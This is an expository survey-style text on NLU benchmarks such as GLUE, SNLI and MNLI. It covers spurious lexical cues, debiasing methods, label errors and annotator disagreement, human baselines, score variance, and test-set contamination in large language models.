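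Those who count any single-word cue as a fault concede that "amazing" does go with praise in film reviews, and that someone who only wants to sort reviews should use the link. But a competent reader knows that the word can be negated or sarcastic and would not judge a review by it alone. On this view, the word-averaging baseline's score of 80 per cent on SST-2 shows a defect in the test, even though the baseline reached that score by using the ordinary meanings of English words.

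To find words that break the rule, Gardner and colleagues use a standard statistical test:

z = (p − p0) / √(p0(1 − p0) / n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p0 is the share we would expect if the word and label were unrelated. For SNLI, p0 is 1/3. Suppose a word occurs 10,000 times, 3,600 of them in neutral items:

z = (0.36 − 0.3333) / √(0.3333 × 0.6667 / 10,000) = 0.0267 / 0.0047 = 5.7

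SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so some will get a fairly high z by luck. To allow for this, Gardner and colleagues set a strict threshold, equivalent to a z of about 5. The invented word exceeds it. A word that occurs five times, always in contradictions, has a z of only 3.2, although it would rank above the negation words on raw PMI. If we treat MNLI's four negation words as one, with 11,158 contradictions in 14,671 items, their z is about 110.

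The test flags many more words in SNLI than PMI would suggest. The two words with the highest z for neutral are "for" and "to", and the word with the highest z for entailment is "there". A high z shows that a link is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't show that the link is useful. A program that answered "neutral" whenever it saw the invented word would be right 36 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

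Gardner and colleagues therefore checked whether models respond to such words. They gave an ALBERT model fine-tuned on SNLI a single word as the premise or the hypothesis and left the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model's probability for the label was higher with the high-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. For a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on RTE, which has far less training data, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points.

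Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that a model may treat a word on its own differently from the same word in a sentence. The words with the highest z probably also include strong cues such as "nobody", so the experiment provides little evidence about "for" and "to" in particular.

### How biased writing produces telltale words

Gardner and colleagues explain telltale words with a simple model of how people write items. A person draws an item from an unbiased pool with two labels. If the item combines a certain word with the label that seems less natural for it, the person discards it with probability r and draws again. Among items with the word, the pool has one of the favoured label for every one of the other. After the discards, 1 − r of the other remain, so the favoured label's share is

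p = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With no bias (r = 0), the share is one half. It is 0.53 if the person discards a tenth of the unnatural items, 0.67 if they discard half, and 1 if they discard them all. Gardner and colleagues don't suggest that anyone writes this way, only that the results look similar.

Collecting more data from the same people does not help, because the share stays at 1 / (2 − r) while z grows with the square root of n. Even with r at 0.1, z reaches 5 once the word has occurred about 9,000 times. A large human-written dataset will therefore almost inevitably fail the strict standard for some common words.

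Hiring more writers helps reduce predictive cues if their habits differ, but not if they all follow the same instructions. Proebsting and Poliak found that instructions shaped word choice when they gave the SNLI instructions to language models. "There" predicted entailment in GPT-4's hypotheses, "catch" predicted neutral in Llama's, and "couch" predicted contradiction in Mistral's. All three words come from the example sentences in the instructions, where they have the same labels.

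Gardner and colleagues also use the model to show that, under strong assumptions, edits remove the bias of single words if they change the label about half the time. They compared two contrast sets. In BoolQ, which consists of yes/no questions about a paragraph, edits changed the label in 43 per cent of cases for the typical word, and almost no word in the edited questions passed the threshold. In the IMDb film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many words that predicted the label as the originals. A contrast set can therefore be a good test of whether a model responds to a change and still contain many words that predict the label.

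### What balancing would remove

Schwartz and Stanovsky object that removing every predictive word would do both too little and too much. They illustrate the first problem with four training items: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set meets the strict standard. A model could learn from these items that "not" reverses the meaning of the word that follows. But it could also memorise the four pairs, and then it would label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

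To prevent this, one could balance pairs of words too, but then "not good" would have to be labelled positive as often as negative, and no model could learn what it means. A dataset balanced for every combination of words up to the length of its longest text would contain nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing would be useful.

Schwartz and Stanovsky's other objection is that many predictive links are knowledge that readers need. Writers leave most things unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with defaults, such as the assumption that people are happy to receive a gift. Some gifts are unwelcome, but a model that had seen happy and unhappy recipients equally often would not learn this sensible default. They want models to keep such defaults and drop them when the context calls for it, except for social stereotypes, which they would rather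 models didn't learn at all.

This argument is stronger against balancing the training data than against balancing the test. A test that describes as many unwelcome gifts as welcome ones could still show whether a model uses the context, as long as nobody treats the score as an estimate of its accuracy on ordinary text.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also show how a default can go wrong. They gave a large RoBERTa fine-tuned on SST-2 the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought." A reader can't tell whether the writer was pleased, but the model answered "positive" with 99.99 per cent confidence. Three methods for identifying the words that most influenced the answer each ranked "great" or "surprise" in the top three. SST-2 has no label for unclear reviews, so the model had to choose positive or negative, but it could have done so with less confidence. We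 can't tell from one sentence how common such errors are.

### Predicting a label and affecting it

A word can predict a label without affecting it. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) imagines reviewers who like pizza and dislike sushi. "Pizza" then predicts praise, but changing "the pizza was delicious" to "the sushi was delicious" does not make the review less favourable.

Conversely, removing the correlation between a word and a label doesn't make the word irrelevant. In the four-item training set above, "not" doesn't predict the label, since it occurs once with each, yet replacing it with "very" reverses the meaning every time. A model that ignored "not" would do no better than guessing on those items.

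Eisenstein uses a small artificial grammar to show how rarely ordinary writing could meet the strict standard. Suppose that 90 per cent of favourable reviews say "is good" and the rest say "isn't bad", while 90 per cent of unfavourable ones say "is bad" and the rest say "isn't good". If the two kinds of review are equally common, "isn't" is uninformative, but 90 per cent of reviews containing "good" are favourable. To make both words uninformative, reviewers would have to use negation in half of all reviews of each kind. Nobody writes like that, so words like "good" would be predictive even without annotator bias.

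Eisenstein considers a cue a problem when it predicts the label without affecting it, as "pizza" does. Other reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but it is hard to imagine one who would use "amazing" as an insult. Distinguishing such cues from words that do affect the label takes knowledge of the task, because counts of words and labels don't show how changing a word would affect the label.

This seems a better standard than the strict one, but it does not settle every case. Both "isn't" and "good" affect the sentiment of a review, so the standard gives no reason to treat negation as more suspect than an adjective. In MNLI, negation is linked with contradiction both because it changes what a sentence means and because the crowdworkers overused it when writing contradictions. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) states that negation does not predict contradiction in text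 produced under more natural conditions, which suggests that most of the correlation in MNLI comes from the workers.

### Cues that a model needs but cannot rely on alone

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) describe cues like "not" with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the cue with something else would change the label, in items that have both the cue and the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cue would produce the label, in items that have neither.

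In a sentiment item such as "The film is not good", "not" is necessary for the negative label, because the review becomes favourable without it. But it isn't sufficient, since adding it to "a wonderful film, and long" gives "a wonderful film, and not long", which is still praise. A director's name is normally neither necessary nor sufficient. Joshi and colleagues call both cues spurious because neither is sufficient, but they want a model to ignore the name and use "not" together with the words around it. A model is at fault if it labels every review containing "not" as negative.

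They put word overlap in NLI in the same category as the word "not". "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", and replacing any of the hypothesis's main words with one that isn't a synonym usually breaks the entailment. Overlap is therefore evidence of entailment, and HANS exposes the mistake of treating it as conclusive.

A researcher can test an irrelevant cue by changing it and checking that the answer stays the same. Changing a necessary cue should change the answer, so the researcher has to keep the cue and change the rest of the item, which may introduce new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the problem by comparing HANS with MNLI development items whose premise contains more than 80 per cent of the hypothesis's words. On the non-entailed items, the smaller BERT scored 12.9 per cent on HANS but 82.5 on MNLI. The larger RoBERTa scored 56.2 and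 93.6.

They conclude that the low HANS scores may partly reflect constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives. This is plausible, but the MNLI items are also easier because up to a fifth of the hypothesis's words can be missing from the premise. If one of those words is "not", a model could use it as a cue to the right answer.

### Training a model to discount a cue

If a cue is known, researchers can try to stop a model from relying on it without collecting new data. A common method is the product of experts, which Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) tested in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. They first train a weak classifier that sees only the cue, for example how many words the two sentences share. They then train the main model on whole items, but multiply its probability for each label by the weak classifier's:

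p(y|x) ∝ p_cue(y|x) × p_main(y|x)

The sign ∝ means that the products are rescaled to add up to 1. Training adjusts the main model to make this combined prediction correct. At test time, the researchers use the main model without the weak classifier.

Suppose high overlap leads the weak classifier to give entailment a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each, while the untrained main model gives every label 1/3. The combined prediction is then 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Standard training raises the main model's score for the right label in proportion to 1 minus that label's combined probability. This factor is 0.2 if the right label is entailment and 0.9 if it is neutral. Without the weak classifier, it would be 0.67 in both cases. The main model therefore learns less from items where the cue predicts the right label and more from the exceptions.

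The mathematical justification assumes that the cue and the rest of the item are independent once the label is known. Clark and colleagues tested what happens when this is false. They added two markers to MNLI hypotheses, one at the start that often matched the label and one at the end that showed whether the first was reliable. When the first marker was unreliable, an unbiased model should have assigned a probability of about 33 per cent to the label that marker indicated. The model they trained with the product assigned 22.5 per cent. It had learned to cancel out the weak classifier's mistakes, so it was biased against the cue once they removed that classifier. A version that learned how much weight to give the weak classifier on each item assigned 34.5 per cent.

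In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) also used cue-only models to give easy items less weight, and reported better results on challenge sets and other entailment datasets.

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that the harder such training pushed a model away from a cue, the more information about the cue its internal vectors contained. This isn't necessarily a failure. Joshi and colleagues offer the sensible explanation that a model has to register "not" to handle "not good" and "not bad" correctly.

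Their experiments support this. They added "!!" to the end of a quarter of MNLI's hypotheses, nearly always neutral ones, as an irrelevant cue to compare with overlap. Erasing the information about "!!" from RoBERTa's vectors hardly affected its accuracy, but erasing the information about overlap sharply lowered its accuracy on high-overlap items that are not entailed, where the shortcut fails.

Balancing the labels did not make overlap irrelevant. When Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on high-overlap items, with equal numbers of each label, it did badly on low-overlap items, especially entailed ones. These often require world knowledge, such as that northern Canada is cold, and the high-overlap items gave the model little training in using it.

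### Filtering out easy items

Researchers can also delete the items that are easy for a simple model. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), which describes a filtering method called AFLite, lists some SNLI items that the method removed. One pairs "The dog is catching a treat" with "The cat is not catching a treat", labelled contradiction. It shows two of the workers' habits, adding negation and changing dogs to cats, and the label is doubtful because both sentences could be true. But AFLite also removed a pair whose premise describes a man smiling behind a food stand and whose hypothesis is "A man smiles". That inference is valid, and a dataset without such items no longer represents the full range of the task.

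Gardner and colleagues examined another set of SNLI items that an existing method had classed as ambiguous. Far fewer words passed their threshold in this set than in a random sample of the same size, and both weak and strong cues became less common. They still find it unsatisfying to discard a whole item because of one word. If a word such as "nobody" occurs almost only in contradictions, filtering may remove it from the data altogether, and a model trained on that data couldn't learn to use it.

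The result of filtering also depends on the model used to filter. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe an arms race in which researchers filter a dataset against current models and larger models nearly solve it within a year or two. On WinoGrande, the set of pronoun puzzles, the best score rose from 79 to 90 per cent. They attribute such gains to models picking up subtler cues, but better language ability would also raise the scores, and researchers can't separate the two effects from scores alone.

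### What happened when BERT discounted its cues

Ravuru and Srivastava applied the product of experts to the cues that their automatic search, UNMASK, found in MNLI. They trained the weak classifier on those cues and then fine-tuned BERT alongside it. The table gives percentage accuracy, averaged over three training runs. The last three columns cover the HANS items on which each overlap rule gives the wrong answer.

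| BERT training | MNLI, matched | HANS overall | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6 | 52.4 | 9.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| Product of experts | 83.7 | 63.8 | 54.3 | 15.3 | 29.0 |

BERT improved by 11.4 points on HANS and lost 0.9 on MNLI, without any HANS items in its training data. RoBERTa, which relied on fewer of the cues, rose from 74.5 to 78.0 on HANS.

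The three runs with the product of experts differed widely, with BERT scoring 50.9, 74.7 and 37.4 per cent on the misleading lexical overlap items. The average gain on HANS is large enough that it is unlikely to be an accident, but the result of any single run is hard to predict. It is also unclear how much the automatic search contributed. When Ravuru and Srivastava instead used telltale words found with PMI, BERT scored 60.5 on HANS in one run, which is within the spread of the UNMASK results.

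The evidence that BERT relied on the cues is good but not perfect. A language model rewrote MNLI items to remove a cue, and a person who checked 50 of them judged that 45 had kept their label. In the other five, the rewriting had softened the meaning, for example from "never" to "rarely", so a lower probability of contradiction might have been correct. The edits also removed several cues at once where they occurred together, so each cue's effect is probably smaller than measured.

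On SST-2, the search found groups of sentiment words such as "horrible" and "awful". Rewriting the reviews without them changed BERT's probability by only about a quarter of a point on average, and Ravuru and Srivastava concluded that BERT wasn't exploiting them. But the rewritten reviews expressed the same opinion in other words, so the result shows only that BERT can predict the sentiment without a particular word when the rest of the review makes the opinion clear. A word like "great" may still decide the answer when the rest is unclear, as it seems to have done in the sentence about the surprising film.

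BERT's handling of overlap changed a great deal but its MNLI score hardly changed, as happened when McCoy and colleagues added HANS items to the training data. This time, however, BERT learned the better behaviour from the MNLI items themselves, which gives some reason to defend MNLI as training data.

The share of the original score that came from shortcuts could be larger or smaller than the loss of 0.9 points, or about 87 of the 9,815 development items. It could be larger because the retrained BERT may still partly use the old cues, or use others that the search missed. It could be smaller because overlap and negation are real evidence, and a model trained to discount them may lose some answers it had previously got right for good reasons.

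The gain on HANS was also not a general gain in inference. The weak classifier's cues included three measures of word overlap, which is what HANS tests. BERT's accuracy on SNLI was 80.1 per cent before retraining and 80.2 per cent after, and the retrained model scored only about 23 to 30 per cent on the three rounds of Adversarial NLI. Even on HANS, it got only a third of the misleading items right, fewer than it would have by guessing.

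## Wrong labels, disputed labels and the human score

Most of the results so far rest on the assumption that GLUE's labels are correct, as does the human score of 87.1, which measures how often ordinary people agree with those labels. A careful reader loses points wherever a label is wrong, and may lose them wherever reasonable people disagree.

### How people took the test

Nangia and Bowman hired crowdworkers for all nine tasks. For each task, workers read short instructions and labelled 20 practice items. They needed only 65 per cent on these to continue, and they could change their answers after seeing the correct ones. Five workers then labelled each of 500 random test items per task (145 for WNLI). Nangia and Bowman took the majority answer as the human one, except for STS-B, where they averaged the five ratings.

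The majority vote raised the human score, because one careless answer out of five rarely changes the result. The workers' brief training lowered it, so Nangia and Bowman called their estimate conservative. Each worker saw 20 labelled QQP pairs, while BERT trained on 364,000.

### Where systems overtook people

XLNet had passed the human average by early July 2019, but Wang and colleagues noted that the best system at the time beat people on only four of the nine tasks. The lead was still uneven across tasks in January 2022, when a model called Vega v1 topped the leaderboard with 91.3. *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives its scores. For tasks with two figures, the table shows their average.

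| Task | People | BERT, 2018 | Vega v1, 2022 | Vega v1 minus people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 69.95 | 80.7 | 83.9 | +13.95 |
| MRPC | 83.55 | 87.35 | 93.55 | +10.0 |
| CoLA | 66.4 | 60.5 | 73.8 | +7.4 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 92.7 | 96.7 | +5.5 |
| WNLI | 95.9 | 65.1 | 97.9 | +2.0 |
| STS-B | 92.65 | 87.05 | 93.3 | +0.65 |
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 97.9 | +0.1 |
| MNLI | 92.4 | 86.3 | 92.0 | −0.4 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 70.1 | 92.4 | −1.2 |

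The differences add up to 38.0 points, or 4.2 points on the average score. QQP, MRPC, CoLA and QNLI account for 97 per cent of the total. People still scored slightly higher on MNLI and RTE, the two larger tests of inference between sentences.

QQP has the largest gap, and Nangia and Bowman doubt that it reflects understanding. They found it hard to write short instructions that matched Quora's labels. Quora labels "How do you prepare for a job interview?" and "How do I prepare for my first job interview?" as duplicates. It does not label a question about which European countries offer mostly free university education to Indian citizens as a duplicate of one about which countries offer free education to Indian students. A person given 20 examples has to guess where Quora draws the line, whereas a system can learn it from thousands.

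BERT's scores with less training data support this. When fine-tuned on 1,000 QQP pairs, BERT had an accuracy of 77.8 and an F1 of 55.8, below the crowdworkers' 80.4 and 59.5. It passed them with 5,000 pairs. It also scored below people on MRPC with only 1,000 examples.

When all five of Nangia and Bowman's workers agreed on a test item, their answer still differed from the official label for 10.6 per cent of QQP pairs and 9.8 per cent of MRPC pairs, compared with at most 1.5 per cent on MNLI and none on SST-2. So for about one in ten of these paraphrase items, either the label is wrong or it follows a standard that five people independently failed to learn.

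On these unanimous items, the human average rose to 93.7 and BERT's to 83.5, which widened the gap from 6.6 points to 10.2. However, this comparison is instead biased towards humans, because it drops the items people found hard.

On CoLA, the workers were asked whether a native speaker of English had said the sentence, which is a different question from the one answered by the linguists who supplied the labels. Five linguistics PhD students, voting on 200 sentences, had earlier scored 71.3. Using that as the human score would cut Vega v1's lead from 7.4 points to 2.5. On QNLI, people were tested on the first release, and BERT gained 1.6 points when it moved to the second, so the human score may be a little low.

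SuperGLUE's human scores have similar problems. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, point out that people and systems answered different sets of items, and that workers on one task earned only $3.60 an hour. They also found wrong labels. In one item, the official answer is that it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, even though the passage calls shower gel a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo.

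### Pairs on which people disagree

Researchers in this field usually say that a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. This definition leaves room for disagreement. Some linguists wanted stricter rules about how much knowledge of the world a reader may use. Others thought that untrained people should judge as they naturally would, and SNLI and MNLI follow this approach. Even RTE's annotators, who worked on smaller and more carefully built sets, agreed on only 80 per cent of items in the first competition and 88 per cent in the third.

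Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested whether more votes would remove disagreement, as they would if carelessness were the only cause. They used about 500 pairs from five datasets, including MNLI and one of the sets that make up RTE, and asked 50 people to rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they removed unreliable workers, each pair had 39 ratings on average.

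For each pair, they set ten ratings aside and fitted two models to the rest. The first was a single bell curve, as one would expect if everybody had the same answer in mind and missed it by varying amounts. The second could use several curves, one for each camp. Most pairs had a single consensus, but for 20 per cent the second model found a second camp with more than a fifth of the weight. The extra curves generally predicted the ten unseen ratings better, so the split was real enough to recur in new ratings.

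In a smaller experiment, raters disagreed more when they saw more context. The variance of their ratings was 0.34 for single words, 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. This suggests that the disagreement doesn't arise just because people imagine different situations around an isolated sentence. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski treat the result as preliminary, since longer texts are also more tiring to judge.

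Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced a dataset called ChaosNLI in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* They collected 100 new labels for each of the 1,599 items in MNLI's matched development set on which only three of the original five labels agreed. To keep out careless workers, they included items with an undisputed answer and blocked anyone who got too many of them wrong.

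The new majority differed from the official label on 31.8 per cent of the items. In one item, a man sees "Adrin's hands cocking back a pair of dragon-hammered pistols", and the hypothesis is that he had spotted Adrin preparing to fire. The official label is neutral, but 94 of 100 people chose entailment, so the label is a poor record of what people think. In another item, 56 people chose contradiction and 44 chose neutral, so no single label could represent their answers well.

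Only the most disputed items were relabelled, so the 31.8 per cent of them whose labels changed is not MNLI's error rate. The changed labels make up about 5 per cent of the whole development set. The true error rate could be higher, because nobody relabelled the other items, or lower, because some of the new majorities were narrow.

Models did much better on items where people agreed. Nie, Zhou and Bansal sorted the SNLI and MNLI items by how divided the 100 answers to each were. Accuracy fell from about 90 per cent on the least divided items to about 50 per cent on the most divided.

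### Telling mistakes from differences of opinion

A 60–40 split among 100 annotators might mean that both answers are defensible, or that 40 people misread the sentence. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to tell these cases apart. Four annotators labelled 500 MNLI items from ChaosNLI and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the reasons, including their own, without being told who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own reason for it.

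The annotators had given 878 different labels to the 500 items, and 749 survived, so about 15 per cent were errors by this standard. The surviving labels averaged 1.5 per item. Both explanations are therefore partly right, because annotators make mistakes on disputed items and many of those items have more than one good answer. These errors are in the new labels, so we can't infer from them how many of MNLI's own labels are wrong.

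Even this method leaves doubtful cases. In one example, the premise is that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the text gives the price in cents, not dollars, but rejected that reason a month later. Two of the other three annotators accepted the reason.

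Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a measurement with several sources of error. In the simplest version of their model, the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t is

Y = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the true label, β_j the difficulty of the item, ρ_i the annotator's lasting tendencies, and σ_ijt passing influences such as tiredness. On the items from *VariErr NLI*, they found evidence for all three kinds of error, and for a fourth that depends on how an annotator and an item fit together. Under this formula, a majority vote with more annotators will average out ρ and σ if the annotators' tendencies differ. But β is the same for everyone, so a sentence that misleads most readers will still get the wrong label from a hundred annotators.

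Language models can now help find wrong labels. In *VariErr NLI*, GPT-4 was the best automatic method for spotting errors, though it did worse than people. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), experts re-examined items from datasets outside GLUE on which language models disagreed with the official label, and found a considerable number of wrong labels in every dataset.

### The remaining errors of a large model

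A strong model's "errors" on MNLI may not be errors if many of the items that models miss are disputed. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 items that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong according to the label, and found some ambiguity in every one. For example, the premise "of course you could annex Cuba but they wouldn't like that a bit" comes with the hypothesis "Annexing Cuba is a great idea." The label is contradiction, which 69 of 100 people chose, but Llama and the other 31 people chose neutral. On another item, Llama gave the answer that 66 people preferred, but was marked wrong because the original label was different.

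Even though all 40 sampled errors looked ambiguous, Llama may still have made some plain mistakes. If 7 per cent of its errors were clear-cut, a random sample of 40 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The researchers also knew which answer they were trying to make sense of, and almost any short sentence looks a little ambiguous to someone searching for a second reading. The examples they print come from ChaosNLI, which contains only disputed MNLI items. If most of the 40 came from there too, we would expect them to look ambiguous.

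*MERGE* (2025) similarly reports that only 30 of the SNLI and MNLI items it used were labelled wrongly by every model tested, and that people disagreed strongly about 66 per cent of those.

Since a single label is a poor standard for such items, Madaan and colleagues also compared the model's probabilities for the three labels with the shares of people who chose them. They used a measure from the ChaosNLI study, the Jensen-Shannon distance. If p is the human distribution, q is the model's, and m is the average of the two, it is

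JSD = √( ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m) ), where KL(p‖m) = Σ p_i log(p_i / m_i)

The distance is zero when the distributions are identical. Suppose a model assigns the Cuba pair a probability of 1 for contradiction and 0 for neutral. Then p is 0.69 for contradiction and 0.31 for neutral, q is 1 and 0, and m is 0.845 and 0.155. With natural logarithms, the two KL terms are 0.075 and 0.168, and the distance is 0.35. The model's top label matches the majority's, but its distribution is far from the human one because it assigns zero probability to neutral, the label 31 people chose.

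In 2020, on the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, the label probabilities from BERT, RoBERTa and similar encoders were at a distance of 0.31 to 0.32 from the distribution of labels chosen by 100 people. Giving every label a probability of one third would have been slightly closer, at 0.30. A second group of 100 people was at a distance of only 0.07 from the first. Larger encoders were no closer to the human distribution than smaller ones.

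Madaan and colleagues found more encouraging results with six Llama and Mistral models. All six beat the equal-thirds baseline on MNLI. The distance between the models' predictions and people's labels shrank with model size and during training, but it was still much larger than the distance between the labels of two groups of people. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems.

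### Chance in small test sets

Even with perfect labels, a score depends on which items happen to be in the test. If a model has a true accuracy p, the standard error of its score on n random items is √(p(1 − p)/n). RTE's development set has 277 items, so at 70 per cent accuracy this is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 277) = 0.028

or about 2.8 points. A 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 65 to 75 per cent. On MNLI's 9,815 matched development items, a model with 85 per cent accuracy has a standard error of only 0.4 points, yet both tasks count equally in the GLUE average. Two models tested on the same items share some of this luck, so the difference between them is usually more reliable than either score.

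The human scores are also uncertain because they come from small samples. People scored 93.6 per cent on 500 RTE items, with a standard error of 1.1 points, which is about the size of the gap between them and Vega v1. Zhong and colleagues describe Vega v1 as the first model to exceed human performance on SST-2 and WNLI, but its margin on SST-2 is 0.1 points. On WNLI, it made three mistakes in 146 items and the crowdworkers made six in 145.

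Those few WNLI items also decided which system ranked first on the leaderboard. Vega v1 got three more of them right than the second-placed system, which made six mistakes. Those three answers added 0.23 points to Vega v1's GLUE average, and it led by only 0.1.

Training adds a second kind of chance, because a different random seed produces a slightly different model. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets and Distributions*, found that the errors of fully trained image classifiers were close to independent of one another. The variance of the score between runs is then

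(1/n²) Σ ε_i(1 − ε_i)

where ε_i is the share of runs that get item i wrong. Suppose every run gives the same answers on 177 of RTE's development items and is right half the time on each of the other 100. The standard deviation between runs is √(100 × 0.25) / 277, or 1.8 points. The best of ten such runs would score nearly three points above the average without being any better.

Jordan tested whether training runs that score well on some test examples also score well on others by training an image classifier 60,000 times and splitting its test set in half. The run with the highest score on one half did no better than average on the other. For the smaller BERT, Jordan likewise found little real difference in quality between fine-tuning runs, so a developer who keeps the run with the best validation score is mostly fitting the validation set. Runs of the larger BERT did differ in quality.

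This applies to new items of the same kind as the test. Jordan found real differences between runs when the test data differed from the training data. Similarly, a hundred BERT models had nearly equal MNLI scores but handled word order very differently on HANS.

### Agreement with the label near the cap

Wrong and disputed labels limit the score a model can get through understanding alone. A model that always gave the answer most people prefer would miss the roughly 5 per cent of MNLI labels that ChaosNLI overturned, and would score about 95. The best MNLI matched score on the GLUE leaderboard in January 2022 was 92.6. Near the limit, a model can still gain by predicting the original annotators' answers, including those most people would reject.

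In MNLI, the person who wrote the hypothesis supplied one of the five votes on its label. When a label won by three votes to two and the writer was in the majority, only two of the other four workers had chosen it. The writer's vote then decided the label, and the wording of a hypothesis often reveals which label its writer intended.

The results on ChaosNLI's MNLI items are what we would expect if models had learned such habits. The table gives the percentage of answers that match each kind of label. The human figures come from a new panel of 100 people, who judged 200 of the items.

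| | Original label | New majority |
|---|---|---|
| New panel of people | 66 | 86 |
| Larger RoBERTa, fine-tuned on SNLI and MNLI | 67.4 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, shown a few examples | 64.0 | 69.7 |

RoBERTa matched the original labels as often as the panel did, but it was 22 points behind the panel in matching the majority label. All nine encoders in the study scored lower on MNLI when the new majority label replaced the original one. Llama, which had not been fine-tuned on MNLI's labels, scored higher, as did four of the other five models that Madaan and colleagues tested.

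Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had found something similar with BERT. On 100 MNLI pairs held out of its training data, BERT matched the original label 82 per cent of the time and the majority label from their own raters 69 per cent of the time. The two labels agreed only 71 per cent of the time. Their raters used a slider, though, and dividing its scale into three labels may account for some of the mismatch.

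The SNLI results count against this explanation. Labels are even easier to predict from the hypothesis alone in SNLI than in MNLI, but on SNLI RoBERTa matched the new majority label more often (78.7 per cent) than the original label (74.9 per cent). Learned habits are therefore a plausible but unproven reason for the MNLI pattern.

Most of GLUE's labels are good enough to separate a weak system from a strong one, and wrong labels can't explain RoBERTa's 30-point lead over the first baselines on RTE. Wrong labels matter much more for the last few points, where a system could raise its score either by interpreting the text more accurately or by predicting the annotators' judgements better.

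## Large language models: cues, memorised items or inference

An encoder learns each GLUE task from thousands of labelled examples. A large language model can attempt the same task from a written instruction, or prompt. For MNLI, the prompt contains a premise, a hypothesis and an instruction to answer in one word whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so the model has no fine-tuning stage in which to learn that MNLI's contradictions often contain "nobody".

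A large language model could have learned MNLI's cues before it was prompted, because its training data may include copies of the dataset. It can also pick up cues from solved examples in the prompt. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) surveys such cases, including the link between shared words and entailment. The model may also have seen the test items during training. If it correctly answers an item whose nouns have been removed, it might be recalling the item, following a cue or inferring the answer from the remaining words.

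### Whether the models have read GLUE

Contamination is the presence of test items in a model's training data. Researchers can search for it if the training data are public. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) reports how many of GLUE's test texts occur in C4, the web text on which Google trained T5. The search ignored capitalisation and punctuation but otherwise required an exact match.

| Task | Share of test texts found in C4, per cent |
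|---|---|
| QNLI | Sentences 53.6, questions 1.8 |
| STS-B | First sentences 18.3, second sentences 18.6 |
| MNLI | Premises 15.2, hypotheses 14.2 |
| CoLA | 14.4 |
| SST-2 | 11.0 |
| RTE | Premises 6.0, hypotheses 10.8 |
| WNLI | Premises 4.8, hypotheses 2.1 |
| MRPC | First sentences 2.7, second sentences 2.7 |

QNLI's high figure is unsurprising because its sentences come from Wikipedia, which many websites copy. The counts cover texts without their labels, and a short sentence can turn up by chance. A looser search looks for shared n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) explains that for GPT-3, OpenAI flagged any test example that shared 13 consecutive words with the training data.

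Studies of prompted models often use GLUE's development sets, whose labels are public, so a model's training data could include both the items and their answers.

Training examples matter too, because a model that has read a task's training data is no longer attempting the task from instructions alone (Li and Flanigan, 2023, *Task Contamination*). Li and Flanigan searched the data used to turn Meta's LLaMA into an assistant called Vicuna, and found 33 examples of RTE, 33 of WNLI and 28 of QNLI. Vicuna beat LLaMA by 10.6, 7.7 and 10.0 points on these tasks, and did worse on SST-2 and MRPC, for which they found no examples. But Vicuna also gained 10.3 points on StrategyQA, a dataset outside GLUE, and they found no examples of that. Some of its gains must have another cause, or the search missed some examples.

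When a model's training data are secret, researchers can test for memorisation by asking the model to complete a dataset item. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, gave GPT-4 the name of the WNLI dataset, a label and a premise in which a dog chases a cat up a tree and "it" waits at the top. GPT-4 completed the item with "The cat waited at the top", exactly as in the dataset. Without the dataset's name, its completion matched less closely. They took this as a sign that GPT-4 had read WNLI. GPT-4 may have done so, but WNLI's hypotheses follow a fixed pattern in which a noun replaces a pronoun, so a model that knew only the pattern could have written the same sentence.

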